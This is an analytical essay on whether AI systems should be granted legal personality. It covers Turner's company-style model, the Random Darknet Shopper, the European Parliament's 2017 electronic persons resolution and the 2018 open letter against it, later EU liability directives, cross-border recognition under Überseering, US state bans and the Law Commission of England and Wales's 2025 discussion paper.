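Turner also asks when an AI system would qualify for personality. The Law Commission notes in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) that theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as criteria. It thinks personality intuitively seems wrong for a spam filter, leaves the case of AI agents open, and says it is not clear that any current system is advanced enough. If the purpose is to compensate victims, it would make more sense to ask whether a system causes harm that nobody else has to pay for, and whether anyone can identify and fund that system.

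Turner writes that an AI legal person "should still need to have ultimate human owners and directors", as companies do. He adds that a company's ultimate owner may instead be a trust for a non-human purpose, such as a charity supporting animals. The requirement would deal with much of the second abuse that Bryson and her co-authors describe, because human directors could instruct lawyers and a court could order the directors to produce records. It would do less about the first abuse, because the owners' liability could still be limited.

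The Law Commission's paper treats limited liability as conditional. English companies must register, name their directors and the people with significant control over them, and file annual accounts. According to the paper, AI persons with owners would probably need similar rules. The port's neighbour could then find out who owned the crane system and roughly how much money it had, though the rules would not increase that amount.

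### Punishing a program

Compensation is only one way to hold someone to account, and the Law Commission's paper says that lawmakers would also need a way to punish an AI person that committed a crime. Turner uses the Random Darknet Shopper, a work by the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik, to discuss this. In 2014 the group gave a program a weekly budget in bitcoin and let it buy items at random from an online black market. The purchases, including ecstasy pills, went on show in a Swiss gallery. The authorities seized the exhibition in January 2015, and in April the artists announced that the Shopper was free.

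Turner notes that the artists never published the code, so he does not know whether the Shopper meets his definition of AI. He assumes for the sake of argument that it does. This assumption is generous, because the program chose its purchases at random. It could not have intended to buy drugs, which would matter for any crime that requires intent.

A court that convicted the Shopper could have taken its bitcoin, but that bitcoin came from the artists. The court could also have deleted the program, but the artists could have run another copy. Neither punishment would have deterred the Shopper, because it could not take punishment into account. An order to exclude drugs from its searches would have worked, and a court could have issued that order to the artists.

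Companies raise the same difficulty. Turner cites a 1981 article on corporate punishment by the American law professor John Coffee. Its title includes the old complaint that a corporation has "no soul to damn" and "no body to kick". Countries differ on whether companies can be criminally liable. Italy introduced a form of such liability only in 2001, and Turner notes that German law has none for enterprises. The human directors that Turner wants for AI persons might respond to a fine as company directors do, but then the AI system's own guilt would add nothing.

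### The objection in 2026

Chesterman wrote in January 2026 that personality for AI "risks reversing accountability". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which he calls "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. He worries about engineers who program autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it. For now he prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm.

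Capital and insurance rules address the objection that an AI system's liability would be an empty formality, at least up to the sums they require. The worry about engineers is harder to answer, because an AI person with £5 million could pay the port's neighbour in full while the people who designed the cranes badly might never have to explain themselves. A statute would need to preserve claims against those designers. Chesterman is closer to Turner than his criticism suggests, since he accepts that lawmakers could create corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies.

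Bryson's objection has broadened since 2017. In a May 2026 blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she says that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would become "a vector of power for capital" if given responsibility. She also says that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that corporations are not people either.

Her point about replication concerns power more than unpaid damages, and Turner's safeguards do little to address it. A firm rich enough to fund one AI person properly could fund ten thousand, each registered, insured and entitled to own land and bring lawsuits. A firm can register ten thousand companies today, but it needs people to run them, and AI persons could do much of that work. Turner's requirement of human directors would slow replication only if the law also limited how many AI persons one human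 could direct.

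## The European Parliament's electronic persons proposal, the backlash and later law

The best-known attempt to put an idea like Turner's into law began in the European Parliament. In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist and vice-chair of its legal affairs committee, suggested that the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons". Parliament adopted a weaker version in February 2017. More than 150 experts attacked it in an open letter in April 2018, and the EU has since moved away from the idea.

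### From Delvaux's draft to paragraph 59(f)

Delvaux's draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), went further than the text Parliament adopted. Her electronic persons would have had "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to pay for damage they caused. She suggested a compensation fund that could also receive investments, donations and payments for a robot's services. She thought that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsible other parties should be for it.

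Her committee reversed that last point in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, issued on 27 January 2017. The committee now wanted the trainer's responsibility to grow with the robot's autonomy, and added that for the time being a human must be responsible, not a robot.

Parliament adopted the resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. In paragraph 59 it asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of all possible legal solutions, and gave six examples:

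- (a) compulsory insurance for some categories of robot
- (b) a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covers
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly take out insurance
- (d) a choice between one fund for all smart robots and a fund for each category
- (e) a public register that links each robot to its fund
- (f) "a specific legal status for robots in the long run"

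Under (f), at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The adopted text added the words "in the long run" to Delvaux's draft and removed her reference to rights.

Turner overstates Parliament's position when he writes in the Legal Futures article that it "proposed legal personality for AI". Parliament asked the Commission to study the option, along with five others that need no new legal person. It also had robots in mind, which it defined as having "at least a minor physical support", so a chatbot or a trading algorithm would not have qualified. Turner's argument covers AI systems of any kind.

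The size of the majority is uncertain. The European Parliament's official summary of the resolution, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parliament's press release at the time gave 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. Members were voting on a long text that also dealt with drones, care robots and jobs, so neither count shows how many of them supported the idea of electronic persons.

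Most of the controversy was about (f), the electronic persons proposal, but (c) comes closer to a liability shield because it would have capped what manufacturers and owners had to pay, without creating a new legal person. Parliament did not say whether electronic persons would be liable instead of manufacturers and owners or as well as them.

### The open letter

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, led the opposition. In a 2016 study for the European Parliament, she had advised it to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction". According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), she wrote the open letter in March 2018, while the Commission was preparing its first AI strategy. In *AI and Robotics*, her appeal for signatures, Nevejans (2018) warned that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots. Delcker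 (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, reported 156 signatories from 14 countries on 11 April. By 8 June there were 257.

Delvaux replied that her critics had read only part of her report. Hansens reports in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she said Parliament had asked for a study of electronic person status, not for its creation. She preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk.

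The signatories argued on technical grounds that supporters of electronic persons wrongly assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for an autonomous robot. They blamed this on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots" (quoted in Gizmodo), science fiction and sensational press coverage. This argument applies to Turner because his pragmatic case depends on an accountability gap. The point about capabilities has aged badly, but the one about liability has held up better, since the 2026 Legal Statement also found that English law can usually identify someone to sue.

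The legal argument was that a robot's status could not follow any of three existing models: the natural person, the company or the trust.

The signatories said that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the rights of humans. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that this argument was circular, because it amounts to saying that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. The objection does not affect Turner's model, which is based on the company rather than the human being. However, the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person", so a legislature that let AI systems own property might also give them a human right.

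The second model is closest to Turner's. The signatories objected that a company has humans to represent and direct it, while a robot does not. This is a fair description of most companies and a good objection to an AI person that nobody controls. Turner's AI persons, however, would also have human owners and directors.

In a trust, a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit or for a purpose such as charity. The signatories rejected this third model, saying it was too complex and would still need a human trustee to manage the robot. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reprints this part of the letter. But a human trustee is an advantage if the purpose of personality is to compensate victims. English trustees are personally liable to outsiders and can then recover the cost from the trust's assets, so a victim would have both someone to sue and a fund to cover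 the damages. English law does this without treating the trust as a person, which suggests that lawmakers could set money aside for an AI system's accidents without making the system a person.

Even if all three objections succeeded, they would show only that lawmakers should not copy an existing model. Parliament had raised the possibility of a new category "with its own specific features and implications", and Turner holds that a legislature can give a legal person whatever rights and obligations it finds useful.

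Nevejans's stronger argument, made to Delcker, was that legal personality would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who signed the letter, called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had raised this liability-shield objection the year before. It applies fully to Turner's version of legal personality because it doesn't depend on whether robots resemble humans.

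### EU liability law since 2018

The Commission's strategy, published on 25 April 2018, did not propose electronic persons. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) called the strategy a "blocking wall" to further discussion, at least for now.

In November 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission reported on liability for AI and other new technologies. It concluded that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes, because the harm they cause can generally be traced to risks that existing legal persons are responsible for. Where it cannot, the experts preferred making new rules for existing legal persons to creating a new kind. They pointed out that an electronic person would need its own assets, that its liability would in effect be limited to those assets, and that claimants would then try to pierce the "electronic veil". They took no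 position on company law questions such as whether an AI system could sit on a board.

Parliament changed course on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they do is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked instead for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems, with liability capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. In a separate resolution on intellectual property the same day, it rejected legal personality for AI partly because of the effect on incentives for human creators. The two resolutions went against Turner's arguments about liability and ownership.

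The EU then revised its product liability rules. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It deals with several of the weaknesses that Turner had found in the 1985 directive:

- Software, including AI systems, counts as a product.
- Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.
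- A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply the updates that keep a product safe.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely.

The directive keeps the rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one came out later. It protects only individuals, so the business that owned the warehouse in the port example could not claim under it.

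In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each member state's law.

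The withdrawal leaves open part of the accountability gap Turner describes, but it was not a step towards electronic persons. All these measures, including the withdrawn one, were meant to make it easier to sue existing legal persons.

### The domino prediction

In 2018 Turner predicted that if a small jurisdiction such as Singapore, Malta or the British Virgin Islands granted AI systems legal personality, other countries would pass similar laws, mainly to compete for business. He added that EU countries must already recognise companies registered in other member states. This recognition would make them accept AI persons created in those states, even if they objected.

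The duty of recognition comes from the European Court of Justice's *Überseering* judgment of 5 November 2002, which Turner cites in his chapter. Überseering, a Dutch company whose shares had all been acquired by Germans living in Germany, wanted to sue a German company over a contract. German law treated Überseering as having moved its centre of administration to Germany, so it could not sue there unless it re-formed as a German company. The court held that Germany had to recognise its legal personality under Dutch law. Protecting creditors or employees might justify some restrictions on foreign companies, the court said, but could not justify refusing to recognise them as legal persons.

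Burri (2018) applies this to AI in *Free Movement of Algorithms*. He argues that if one member state's law allows a company that "houses" an AI system, similar to Bayern's memberless LLC, the other member states must recognise it. They could act against it only if no human controlled it, and even then they could not deny its personality. They could require it to name, for instance on its letterhead, a human who would answer for its crimes. Burri thought this route was more promising than electronic persons at EU level, which the EU probably lacked the power to create.

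An AI system that was itself a legal person would be a harder case than a company. The EU treaties extend freedom of establishment to companies and "other legal persons", unless they are non-profit-making, so a Maltese AI person that traded for profit could argue that it is covered. But *Überseering* concerned an ordinary company, and judges might not extend the rule to something so different.

Recognition would also have less effect than the word "domino" suggests. Of Turner's three candidates, only Malta is in the EU. If a Maltese AI person injured someone in Germany, a German court might have to accept it as a defendant, but would normally apply German law to the accident and could hold a German operator liable as well. The larger risk is that recognition could weaken national safeguards. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice made Denmark register a branch of an English company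 whose owners had chosen English law to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rules. A country that required AI persons to be well funded might similarly have to admit poorly funded ones from elsewhere in the EU.

Outside the EU, recognition depends on each country's own rules. Turner also cites the 1991 case in which the English Court of Appeal let an Indian temple sue, presumably because it shows that English judges can accept a kind of foreign legal person that English law does not have.

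No country appears to have made an AI system a legal person by December 2026, so Turner's prediction that others would follow the first remains untested. The nearest thing to a test comes from American company law. In 2021 Wyoming created a form of LLC for groups that organise themselves through blockchain software, and allowed algorithms to manage it. Tennessee and Utah passed laws for similar organisations within two years. This supports Turner's view that small jurisdictions copy one another's new legal forms. But in each case the legal person is the organisation, and the software is only a means of managing it.

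### State bans, and the Law Commission's paper

Idaho banned legal personality for AI in 2022, and North Dakota copied the ban in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which in June listed bills pending in five more states. None of these states was responding to a country that had granted AI legal personality. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* recounts that Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

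The wording of the bans matters for Turner's prediction. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity may neither grant legal personhood to AI "nor recognize" it. On its face, this would stop Utah's authorities from accepting an AI person created in Malta or Singapore. Idaho's ban also covers "inanimate objects". Its legislators added a clause, printed in *Idaho Legislation*, confirming that companies and towns keep their legal personhood, evidently because they saw that a rule against non-human persons could also apply to legal persons the state relies on every day.

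Some of the political debate is about human-like status. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also mentioned people trying to marry their AI companions. Companies are also man-made, and they have many legal rights but cannot marry. Legislatures can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that they close the question permanently, but a ban puts the burden on whoever wants to try even a narrow form of AI personhood.

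The Law Commission of England and Wales has been more open to the idea. Its discussion paper, dated 31 July 2025 in MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025), calls legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option that lawmakers are likely to consider more often if the technology advances quickly. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports three reasons in favour. Personality could fill gaps in liability, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and give AI systems a reason to avoid liability. These closely match three of Turner's four benefits, leaving out only the ownership of AI creations. The reasons against are that developers could use AI systems as liability shields, and that letting the systems hold enough money to be meaningfully accountable would be complicated.

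The second reason in favour and the first reason against describe the same effect. The Commission leaves open whether the owners of an AI person should have limited liability.

The Commission also asks how a court would judge an AI person accused of negligence. A human surgeon must meet the standard of a reasonable surgeon, but an AI system may be much better than surgeons at some parts of the job and worse at others. Turner had raised a similar problem with Abbott's "reasonable computer".
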